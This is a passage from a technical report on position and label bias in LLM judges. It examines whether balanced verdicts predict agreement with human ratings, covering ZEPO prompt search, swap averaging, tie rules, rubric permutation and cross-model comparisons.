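Zhou and colleagues varied the wording of a judge's instruction rather than the order of examples. They wrote one instruction for each criterion, such as coherence or fluency, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase it. They kept the rest of the prompt the same, which consisted of the source text, two candidate summaries labelled A and B, and a place for the answer. The judges were Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, two small open-weight models.

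For each paraphrase, Zhou and colleagues computed the slot share p and the correlation between the judge's ranking of the texts and human scores. The correlations ranged from near zero for the worst prompts to above 0.4 for the best. They were highest close to an even split (p = 0.5) and lower on either side, and Zhou and colleagues describe the points as "nearly perfectly fitted to a quadratic regression function".

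They don't report coefficients, a measure of fit or the number of prompts. The horizontal axis of their plot is marked only at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which suggests that no prompt had a slot share of 0.8 or more. The fall on the right is therefore based on a narrower range of slot shares than the rise on the left.

A second analysis compares balance with three other scores that need no human labels. Confidence is the average certainty of the judge's probabilities. Context-free confidence is the same quantity with "N/A" in place of the texts. The calibration score comes from batch calibration and is

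−|(1/N) Σ (log p_A − log p_B)|,

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two letters on a pair. It is zero if the leans towards A and B cancel over the whole set.

| Label-free score | Spearman correlation with the judge's performance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of verdicts | 0.95 | below 0.001 |
| Calibration | 0.75 | below 0.001 |
| Context-free confidence | 0.36 | above 0.1 |
| Confidence | −0.25 | above 0.1 |

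The p-values imply that the study compared between 16 and about 22 prompts, if all four rows use the same prompts and standard tests. A correlation of 0.75 reaches p < 0.001 only with at least 16 data points, and a correlation of 0.36 stays above p = 0.1 only with at most about 22. With 20 prompts, the 95% interval around 0.95 runs from about 0.87 to 0.98, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the link. But the correlation doesn't show the shape of the curve, because a rank correlation would be equally high for a parabola and a tent-shaped curve.

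Balance and the calibration score both measure how far the model leans toward one slot on real inputs. Balance may have done better because it depends only on the model's verdicts, as human agreement does, while the calibration score also changes with the model's confidence. If one prompt multiplies the model's log-odds by ten on every pair, the calibration score becomes ten times as large even though no verdict changes.

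The correlation for context-free confidence is weak and not significant, and its sign is the opposite of what one would expect if a good prompt left the judge undecided on empty texts. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a model's lean on an empty input was only weakly related to accuracy on SST-2, and that a mismatch with the known label shares on real inputs was a better guide. A lean on "N/A" is easy to measure but may differ from the lean on actual texts.

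### The search for an even prompt

Zhou and colleagues used the curve to justify an automatic search, which they named ZEPO, for zero-shot evaluation-oriented prompt optimization. Its objective is a fairness score. For J possible verdicts with output shares p_j, the score is

fair = −(1/J) Σ |1/J − p_j|.

With two verdicts this reduces to −|p − 1/2|, the skew with a minus sign. A score of −0.417 therefore means a slot share of either 0.083 or 0.917. For two labels, entropy also falls steadily as p moves away from one half, so GlobalE would rank any set of prompts in the same order. ZEPO is new in that it varies the wording of an instruction and uses the known target that a pairwise task provides.

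The search has five rounds:

1. GPT-3.5 writes five paraphrases of the current instruction. Its own prompt asks for diverse and creative wording but tells it to keep the name of the criterion.
2. The judge compares the same kind of unlabelled pairs under each paraphrase.
3. A program computes the slot share and the fairness score of each paraphrase.
4. The paraphrase with the highest score becomes the current instruction for the next round.

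The published algorithm compares the new paraphrases only with one another, so a round can end with a prompt that produces less balanced preferences than the one it began with. Testing each instruction takes 2,400 comparisons on SummEval and 840 on News Room, both sets of news summaries, and 1,200 on TopicalChat, a set of dialogues. With 25 paraphrases, one search on SummEval takes 60,000 comparisons. The comparisons come from only 10 articles on SummEval, 20 on News Room and 60 dialogues on TopicalChat.

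The search does find even prompts. Zhou and colleagues list the scores before and after for five criteria, without stating which judge produced them.

| Criterion | Score before | Slot share before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.288 | 0.212 or 0.788 | −0.007 |
| Fluency | −0.417 | 0.083 or 0.917 | −0.018 |
| Consistency | −0.295 | 0.205 or 0.795 | −0.012 |
| Relevance | −0.3625 | 0.138 or 0.863 | −0.0003 |
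| Informativeness | −0.217 | 0.283 or 0.717 | −0.001 |

The starting prompts were badly skewed. By the limits from counting, a judge with a slot share of 0.083 can agree with humans on at most 58.3% of pairs, so almost any change towards balance could have raised agreement. The final scores are too close to zero to rank the prompts. A slot share near one half would have a standard error of about 0.01 even if the 2,400 comparisons were independent, and they aren't, because they involve summaries of the same ten articles. A score of −0.0003 is therefore no better evidence of balance than −0.007, and when several paraphrases score this close together, the search is choosing among them by chance.

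The winning paraphrases also changed what the judge had to look for. The original relevance instruction penalised a summary for leaving out key facts and for adding irrelevant ones. The optimised version mentions neither fault, and the judge has to choose the summary that "closely matches the main points of the article using similar language". The original consistency instruction defined errors, contradictions and distortions as failures. In the new one, the main criterion is how well a summary captures the ideas, details and tone, and the instruction to note mistakes comes only after that. These changes could easily affect sensitivity, so the experiment did not vary the lean alone.

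### What the search gained

The next table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores for the hand-written instruction and for the one that ZEPO found.

| Dataset and criterion | Mistral, hand-written | Mistral, ZEPO | Llama-3, hand-written | Llama-3, ZEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Room, coherence | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| News Room, relevance | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| News Room, informativeness | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
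| News Room, fluency | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| TopicalChat, naturalness | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| TopicalChat, engagement | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

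The correlation rose in 20 of the 22 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one. On the two sets of summaries, the mean correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3. The paper reports these gains as 17% and 10%, but they are differences between correlations. For Llama-3 on TopicalChat, the paper reports a mean of 0.05 before the search and 0.30 after it, but the three criteria in the table average 0.08 before and 0.29 after, a gain of 0.21 rather than 0.25.

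This is good evidence that a user with a heavily skewed prompt and a weak judge should look for another prompt, but weaker evidence that they should choose it by balance. The baseline is a single hand-written instruction, and the paper doesn't compare its results with those from a randomly chosen paraphrase. If the hand-written instructions were unusually bad, a random paraphrase would also have improved on them. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their selected orders with the average of all orders and with the best ones according to true labels. A similar test for ZEPO would show how much of the available gain comes from selecting for balance.

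One of the two exceptions is the consistency prompt for Llama-3, which did no better after the search than before it. If the published score for consistency belongs to Llama-3, removing a skew of almost 0.3 did not improve the prompt's performance.

A pairwise judge with balanced preferences also didn't always beat a simpler method. Zhou and colleagues had the same models rate each summary on its own, either with a single score or with G-Eval, which averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. One of these methods did better than ZEPO in five of the 16 combinations of model and criterion on the summary data. For relevance on SummEval, plain scoring with Llama-3 reached 0.46, while ZEPO reached 0.39.

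### What the outcome measures

The vertical axis of the curve is the Spearman correlation between human scores and a ranking of the candidate texts. Zhou and colleagues produced this ranking with PairS, a method that feeds a judge's pairwise verdicts into a sorting algorithm. This measure of human agreement differs from the one used in the previous sections.

The ends of this curve also follow from arithmetic. If a judge always picks slot A, the sort returns an order unrelated to quality, so the expected correlation is zero. Between the ends, a preference for one slot may damage a ranking more than it damages agreement on random pairs, because a sorting algorithm tends to compare texts that are close in the ranking, where a small preference is often enough to decide the verdict. The curve could therefore be steeper than a curve of pairwise agreement for the same prompts.

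On the summary data, the search raised Mistral's Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.18 to 0.35, and Llama-3's from 0.35 to 0.45. If the judge's scores and the human scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of pairs that the judge and humans put in the same order rose from roughly 56% to 62% for Mistral and from 62% to 65% for Llama-3. Even after optimisation, these were poor judges compared with GPT-4 in the data of Zheng and colleagues, although the tasks and the human raters differ.

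The curve therefore comes from a part of the range where skew was extreme and sensitivity was low. It covers two small models, three datasets and paraphrases derived from one instruction per criterion. The experiment included no judge comparable to one that starts at a slot share of 0.55 and agrees with humans on 80% of pairs.

The description of the released code, cambridgeltl's *Code for Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, makes a broader claim than the paper. It says that ZEPO, with enough random pairs, can reduce position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference bias "in one goal". That can't be right for the last two. A judge that always prefers the longer text already has a perfect fairness score when the order is random, so changing the prompt can't improve the score.

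### Balance after swap averaging

Zhou and colleagues also combined their search with swap averaging, which means judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. The correlations below are for News Room with Llama-3.

| Criterion | Hand-written prompt | ZEPO | Hand-written prompt, swap averaging | ZEPO, swap averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
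| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Swap averaging with the original prompt beat ZEPO on all four criteria, with a mean gain of 0.13 compared with 0.08. When the judge already used both orders, ZEPO's prompt search added only 0.03 on average. Most of that came from informativeness, while relevance did not change and fluency fell by 0.01. Much of the search's benefit therefore comes from removing the judge's preference for one answer position, which a user can do with any prompt by running twice as many judgments.

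The results for coherence on SummEval, again with Llama-3, are harder to reconcile with the idea that balance identifies good prompts. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that prompts perform differently mainly because they bias the judge towards a slot. After swap averaging, every paraphrase had a slot share between about 0.495 and 0.510, so the paraphrases barely differed in slot bias. Yet their correlation with humans still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43, or by the conversion above from about 59% to 65% of pairs in the right order. That range is wider than the average gain from ZEPO for the same judge. The paraphrases must differ in how well they help the judge tell better summaries from worse ones, a sensitivity that the slot share cannot measure.

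Zhou and colleagues instead see a similar quadratic curve among the averaged results and conclude that their finding still holds. That conclusion depends on what a slot share of 0.495 or 0.510 means after averaging, which depends on how they sampled the pairs.

The paper doesn't state whether the judge saw every pair in both orders, but the comparison counts suggest that it did. SummEval has 240 comparisons per article (16 × 15), News Room has 42 per article (7 × 6), and TopicalChat has 20 per dialogue (5 × 4). These are the numbers of ordered pairs among 16, 7 and 5 candidates, counting each pair once in each order.

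In such a design, swap averaging removes slot skew. Both showings of a pair use the same two averaged probabilities, so the same text wins from slot A in one showing and from slot B in the other. The slot share is then exactly one half for every prompt, unless there are ties. Rounding could cause small deviations. If a judge gives slot A nearly all the probability in both orders, each text averages almost exactly one half, and a rounding error or a default rule decides the verdict. A curve built on such deviations would reflect how often the judge strongly favors one slot whichever text is in it, which swap consistency measures directly.

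If the averaged results instead use one random order per pair, the deviations are mostly chance, because the texts the judge prefers will land in slot A slightly more or less than half the time. With 2,400 independent pairs, this alone gives a standard error of 0.01, about as large as the whole reported spread. Under either design, the remaining deviation is not a position preference that better wording could remove, so a quadratic fitted to about 20 such points does not support choosing prompts by balance.

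### Rewording newer judges

No known study replicates the curve with judges from 2025 or 2026. Several recent experiments reword a judge's instructions, but they measure how stable the verdicts are and don't relate slot share to human agreement.

The largest experiment is in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL on a range of judging tasks, using the original prompt and four paraphrases for each task. When a judge ran on the same prompt five times, its answers agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. (Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels.) Across the paraphrases, the average kappa was 0.40. Human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80, so the rewording had not made the tasks ambiguous to people.

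The effect on human agreement was much smaller. Subasic and colleagues compared the original prompt with the best of the five on three datasets. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.44 on one dataset and from 0.47 to 0.49 on Topical-Chat, and stayed at 0.49 on the third, so choosing the best wording added at most 0.02. Zhou and colleagues found differences ten times as large, but the two studies are only loosely comparable. Subasic and colleagues' judges were newer and mostly larger, and they scored single answers instead of choosing between two, so they could not lean towards either slot. That alone would explain why wording mattered less to the correlation.

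Two experiments did include pairwise choices. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two judges on ten questions, using two equivalent prompts with 20 runs each. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, switching prompts changed which answer won most of the runs. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items with human labels. Each judge received each item under two prompt wordings, twice per wording, so the study could subtract the judge's own noise from the effect of rewording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, at roughly three times the loss on the next most affected task. The two pairwise tasks were steadier.

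Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a stable judge can still be inaccurate, because one that is wrong in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect stability score. An earlier version of their benchmark always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect, and they withdrew it. The rebuilt version has five wordings per task, two pairwise tasks, human labels and complete logs of the judges' decisions. Those logs could be used to test whether the wordings that produce more even verdicts also agree better with humans, which Bellibatlu and colleagues did not do.

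Later work on improving judge prompts has mostly relied on other signals. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start without labels, then collect human labels for a small, varied sample and revise the prompt to fit them. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly revise a judge's prompt to reduce its error against human ratings of e-commerce conversations, and found that no single optimiser worked best everywhere. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a search that uses no labels, but it improves prompts that produce answers rather than judge prompts. An LLM judge compares the outputs of two prompts and the search favours the winner, so the result depends on the quality of the judge. In a small check with ten human raters and 20 examples, an average of 87% of the raters preferred the output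 that the judge had scored higher.

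## Experiments that change the balance directly

A more direct test than comparing prompts is to keep the instructions and texts fixed, add or remove a skew in the judge's verdicts, and check whether its agreement with humans changes. Comparing prompts can't separate a judge's tendency to favor one verdict from its sensitivity.

### Swap averaging

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, introduced swap averaging under the name balanced position calibration. Their judge scores both answers from 1 to 10, scores them again after they trade places, and the answer with the higher average wins. Suppose that a judge rates answer X one point above answer Y on content, but adds two points to the lead of whichever answer comes first:

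| Order | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 9 | 6 | X |
| Y first | 7 | 8 | Y |
| Average | 8 | 7 | X |

With either order alone, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Averaging over both orders picks X, because each answer gets the first-slot bonus once and the bonuses cancel.

Wang and colleagues tried this on 80 questions answered by ChatGPT and by Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight chatbot. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, so the first answer won at most 10% of comparisons across the two orders. Three of the researchers also labeled the comparisons. The calibrated method raised ChatGPT's agreement with their labels from 44.4% to 58.7% and GPT-4's from 52.7% to 62.5%.

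Most of that gain came from two changes unrelated to order. The new method made the judge write its explanation before its scores, and it averaged six samples. With all six samples in a single order, ChatGPT reached 55.6% and GPT-4 reached 60.9%. Splitting the six samples between the two orders added 3.1 and 1.6 points respectively, or one to three questions out of 80.

A short calculation shows when averaging should help. As before, let C be the swap consistency. Averaging leaves the consistent verdicts alone and replaces the two conflicting verdicts on a locked pair with one. Let r be the share of locked pairs on which that one verdict matches the human. A single showing is right on half of the locked pairs, so

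gain in agreement = (1 − C)(r − 1/2).

Averaging removes the slot skew for any value of r, but it raises agreement only if the judge can still tell the answers apart on the pairs where order decides the verdict. If the judge ignores the content of those pairs, r is one half and agreement doesn't change. If its threshold is shifted, the judge still has some weak evidence on those pairs. With d = 0.84 and a slot share of 0.6, r is about 0.57 and averaging raises agreement by 1.5 points.

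Data from recent judges make it possible to estimate r. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran 18 judges on 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Not all of the reference labels are human preferences. Averaging changed accuracy by less than one point for 17 of the judges, and the other lost accuracy because many of its outputs were invalid. Li and colleagues call averaging "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy".

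Of the fifteen main LLM judges, eleven each gave a valid verdict on all but one or two pairs. Together they reversed their verdict 1,425 times when the answers swapped places. The published figures for accuracy after averaging, and for verdicts that were right in both orders, imply that averaging settled about 52% of these reversals correctly, barely better than chance. GPT-4.1, a typical case, picked the first slot 60% of the time on JudgeBench, and averaging left its accuracy on all 1,850 pairs unchanged.

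One apparent exception is mostly due to an unfavourable starting order. Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.1 points on 270 JudgeBench pairs, the only gain that remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of judges. The same figures imply that over all 350 pairs this judge was right 76% of the time in the original order and 85% in the reverse order, so a user who had started with the reverse order would have seen no gain.

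Swap averaging helped the small judges in Zhou and colleagues' study much more, and it helped them more than searching for a prompt that produced balanced preferences. Those judges had extreme skews, so order probably decided many pairs that they could otherwise tell apart. In strong judges, order mostly decides pairs that are too close or too hard for them.

Some methods learn a correction from swapped pairs instead of averaging every pair. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) fits an increasing function that converts the raw probability of a label such as "A" into a corrected one. The fit uses no human labels and rewards corrected probabilities that favour the same answer after the answers swap positions or letters. A function that returns 0.5 for every pair would meet both conditions perfectly, so *CalibraEval* needs an extra term that pushes the probabilities apart. An increasing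 function also can't change which of two raw probabilities is higher, so this method, like other calibration, moves only the threshold.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a more flexible correction that adjusts the judge's probabilities across many groups of pairs at once, such as pairs that include an answer from the judge's own model family. The correction reduced the biases and improved the judge's predictions of human preferences.

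### Calling a tie when the orders disagree

Many evaluations combine the two orders by a cruder rule that counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. *Judging the Judges* tested this rule with five models in 2025. When the two answers were identical, each model picked the two slots at rates within 4 percentage points of each other, so there was little slot skew to remove. The table gives agreement with human labels in percent.

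| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

The rule helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The difference comes from ties. Humans called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the five judges did so for only 3–4%. The rule raised that share to 13–21%, and some of the new ties matched human ties. LLMBar has no ties, so each new tie is an error. If the better answer were equally often in each position, judging in a single order would get half of the conflicting pairs right, and GPT-4o's 11.1-point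 loss would mean that its verdicts conflicted on about 22% of pairs.

A judge's output distribution can closely match the human one even when its agreement with humans is poor. On the 400 MT-Bench pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 with its basic prompt gave 161 verdicts for A, 141 for B and 98 ties, while the human labels were 158, 145 and 97. Its agreement with humans was 58.0%, the lowest of the five judges. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the ties fell to 14 and the distribution moved far from the human one, but agreement rose to 65.2%. Many of the original ties must have been on pairs that humans had not labeled as ties.

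### Permuting the scores in a rubric

A judge that rates one text at a time has no answers to swap, but it still chooses from a list of scores. A typical prompt lists the scores 1 to 5 with a description of each, and the judge may favour the top or the bottom of the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in six open-weight judges.

They presented each text with the scores in ten orders: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of the reversed list. Each score therefore appears twice in each position, so a judge that responds only to the text should pick each position 20% of the time, however unevenly it uses the scores. This gives rubric scoring a known target, like the even split between slots in a pairwise test. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead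 picked the first position too often, at 27.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

Xu and colleagues compared three methods that each used ten judgments per text, because averaging any ten judgments can reduce noise, whether or not their orders are balanced. One method used the balanced orders, one used ten random orders, and one repeated the usual, fixed order ten times. The gap between balanced and fixed orders is meant to isolate the effect of removing bias, and the gap between balanced and random orders shows whether exact balance matters. The next table gives the gain in correlation with human scores from using balanced rather than fixed orders, on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of stories. Asterisks mark significant gains.

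| Judge | Gain on HANNA | Gain on SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.075* | +0.083* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.021 | +0.018* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.009 | +0.050* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.076* | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.004 | +0.035* |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.070* | +0.027* |

Balanced orders beat the fixed order in 8 of the 12 combinations and never did significantly worse. They beat random orders in only two combinations, by about 0.015. A few shuffled lists give most of the benefit. For the judges that improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain and five gave about 85%.

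The equal budget doesn't completely separate bias from noise. The judges ran at temperature 0, where a model gives almost the same output every time, so repeating one order ten times averages out very little. In a follow-up test, these repetitions recovered only 8% of the gain from balancing. Ten different orders average out both the judge's reactions to particular arrangements of the list and its general preference for a position. Random orders do too, so their good performance can't show which of the two matters.

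Xu and colleagues conclude that permutation helps mainly judges with a strong bias, as would be expected if its main benefit were removing the general lean, but the relation in their results is loose. Gemma-3-27B on SummEval had the strongest lean and gained 0.027, while Qwen3.5-27B on HANNA had a much milder lean and gained 0.076. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the strength of the lean (their chi-squared statistic divided by dataset size) and the gain is about 0.36, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few points.

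*PRISM* (2026) separates the two effects more directly. A judge scored 16 summaries of the same document in one call, under 32 different orders. Constant preferences for certain positions accounted for 2.7% of the variation that order caused. Another 93% came from interactions between order and summary, in which an arrangement that raised one summary's score lowered another's, so a tally of positions would miss nearly all of the effect of order. Averaging scores across eight orders raised the correlation with expert scores from 0.587 to 0.647, the same as when the judge scored each summary separately.

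A judge with an even tally can still change many of its rankings when the answer order changes. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest lean of the six judges, but switching from the fixed to the balanced orders changed which of four answers it ranked first on 21–38% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

Greater stability doesn't always improve accuracy. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ways of choosing which four orders to average. On items where the order could change the result, the better method reduced Gemma-4's changes from 16.0% to 10.5% and raised its accuracy by 2 points. For Llama-3.1, it reduced the changes from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised accuracy by only 0.06 points.

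### Adding a skew

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, ran the experiment in the other direction, making a judge more skewed. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decides whether a model's answer to a question about a video matches a reference answer. The prompt includes four worked examples with verdicts, and the researchers varied how many of those verdicts were Yes. The answers being judged stayed the same, so any change in the judge's verdicts had to come from the examples. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

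This is a label skew, so the target is the human acceptance rate, which was 56.5% on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA. The next table gives agreement, kappa and sensitivity (d′, twice the d used earlier), all calculated from the published error counts.

| Dataset | Yes:No in the examples | Judge accepts | Agreement | Kappa | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1:3 | 58.0% | 68.5% | 0.36 | 0.93 |
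| NExT-QA | 2:2, first set | 55.5% | 59.0% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| NExT-QA | 2:2, second set | 55.0% | 65.5% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| NExT-QA | 3:1 | 86.0% | 63.5% | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| MSVD-QA | 1:3 | 64.0% | 69.5% | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| MSVD-QA | 2:2, first set | 61.5% | 63.0% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| MSVD-QA | 2:2, second set | 66.0% | 70.5% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| MSVD-QA | 3:1 | 83.0% | 67.5% | 0.21 | 0.71 |

Using three Yes examples out of four raised the acceptance rate on NExT-QA by about 30 points. Using three No examples changed it very little, so the share of Yes verdicts doesn't simply follow the share of Yes examples. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards Yes, and that Yes examples amplify this lean while No examples only offset it. But they did not record the probabilities that would test this, and with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than humans did in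 three of four cases.

The large skew affected agreement surprisingly little. On both datasets, the judge with mostly Yes examples agreed with humans more often than the judge with the first balanced set. Its kappa was also slightly higher on NExT-QA (0.195 against 0.168) and nearly the same on MSVD-QA (0.209 against 0.211). On NExT-QA, the example set that brought the judge's acceptance rate closest to the human rate was the worst of the four.

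The skewed judge's sensitivity (d′) lies within the range of the other three on both datasets, so the Yes examples seem to have moved its threshold without making it worse at telling good answers from bad ones. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would agree with humans on about 66% of the NExT-QA answers, under 3 points more than it did. Differences in sensitivity between example sets had a larger effect on agreement. The two balanced sets produced almost the same acceptance rate on NExT-QA, but their agreement differed by 6.5 points.

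The skew was a serious problem for other purposes, such as measuring accuracy. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge with mostly Yes examples gave the video model an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 54–57% under the other three sets of examples. Changing the judge's examples could therefore make the same model appear to improve by more than 25 points.

Only one set in the comparison had mostly Yes verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix can't explain a jump of this size, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. Prompts with a single Yes example also led to more acceptances than prompts with a single No example. Each agreement figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the exact ranking of the four sets is uncertain. Still, the counts don't suggest that a 30-point skew made this judge much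 worse than its alternatives.

### Does skew hide discernment or show its absence?

In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the judge could still tell answers apart when its threshold was skewed. The strong judges tested by Li, Miao and colleagues could barely do so on pairs where the order of the answers decided the verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for an ability to tell answers apart that the judges' verdicts didn't show. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human preference from a judge's internal activations, and compared its predictions with the judge's own verdicts. The table shows the average percentage agreement with human labels for 50 open-weight judges on five of the eight benchmarks and across all eight.

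| Benchmark | Raw verdict | Both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 |
| MT-Bench | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 |
| JudgeBench | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| Mean of all eight | 57.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 |

On the easy pairs, slot bias hid much of the judges' ability to identify the better answer, and averaging the two orders recovered 12.5 points without any human labels. On JudgeBench, where the pairs are hard, averaging added 3 points and the probe added nothing more. A judge can therefore produce skewed output whether or not it is able to do the task, and the tally of its verdicts looks the same either way.

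Removing the slot bias lowered agreement with humans on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The judges preferred the longer, more polished answer, which is usually the wrong one in these pairs. The slot bias had partly hidden this preference by making some verdicts depend on order instead. The signal detection model predicts this reversal for a judge that tends to prefer the answers humans reject.

The probe did far better on the same pairs, and a version given fuller activations reached 84.6%. Part of this accuracy comes from a length shortcut, since a rule that always prefers the shorter answer gets 79.9% on this set. After the researchers controlled for length and eight other surface features, the version with fuller activations still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect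 and that rebalancing the slots can't recover.

The probe is trained on human labels for the same kind of pairs, so it is not a label-free check. Its success also does not prove that the judge used this information, because a classifier can find a pattern in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's decision. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether that is the case here.

They also edited the activations directly. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, reduced position bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. In another experiment, removing the direction in the activations that encodes length lowered the judges' length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but their agreement with humans stayed the same.

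## Comparisons across judge models

Users who need a judge often have to choose between models rather than between paraphrases of one prompt. Three studies from 2026 include enough data to check whether balance helps with that choice. None reports how skew correlates with agreement with humans, so the rank correlations below were calculated for this report from the published tables.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

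In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, from the small open model Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All ran at temperature 0, and most used little or no built-in reasoning. They judged 2,391 MT-Bench pairs labeled with human preferences, 350 JudgeBench pairs with an objectively correct choice, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

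The researchers measured skew only on MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. The table lists nine of the judges, from least to most skewed.

| Judge | Skew (MT-Bench) | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |
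| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

Across all 21 judges, the Spearman correlation between skew and kappa is −0.15 on MT-Bench, −0.50 on RewardBench and −0.61 on JudgeBench. These estimates are rough because there are so few judges, with 95% intervals of about −0.55 to 0.3 for MT-Bench and −0.8 to −0.2 for JudgeBench. More skewed judges therefore tended to be worse at finding the correct answer, but there is little sign that they were worse at matching human preferences. On the untied MT-Bench pairs, using raw agreement instead of kappa gives a correlation of −0.30, which is also compatible with no relation.

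Some of the exceptions are large. GPT-5.4-mini has the fifth-smallest skew of the 21 judges but the lowest MT-Bench kappa. DeepSeek V3.2 has the third-largest skew but the third-highest kappa. A user who chose the more balanced of these two would get 5.7 points less raw agreement with humans.

The shifted-threshold model predicts a weak relation between skew and agreement for the 19 judges with a skew below 0.10. If a judge would agree with humans on 83% of pairs without any lean, its agreement falls by only about 0.4 percentage points at the median skew of 0.045, and by 1.7 points at DeepSeek's 0.094. Raw agreement varies by 6.3 points across all 21 judges, so among those 19, differences in sensitivity should affect agreement much more than differences in lean.

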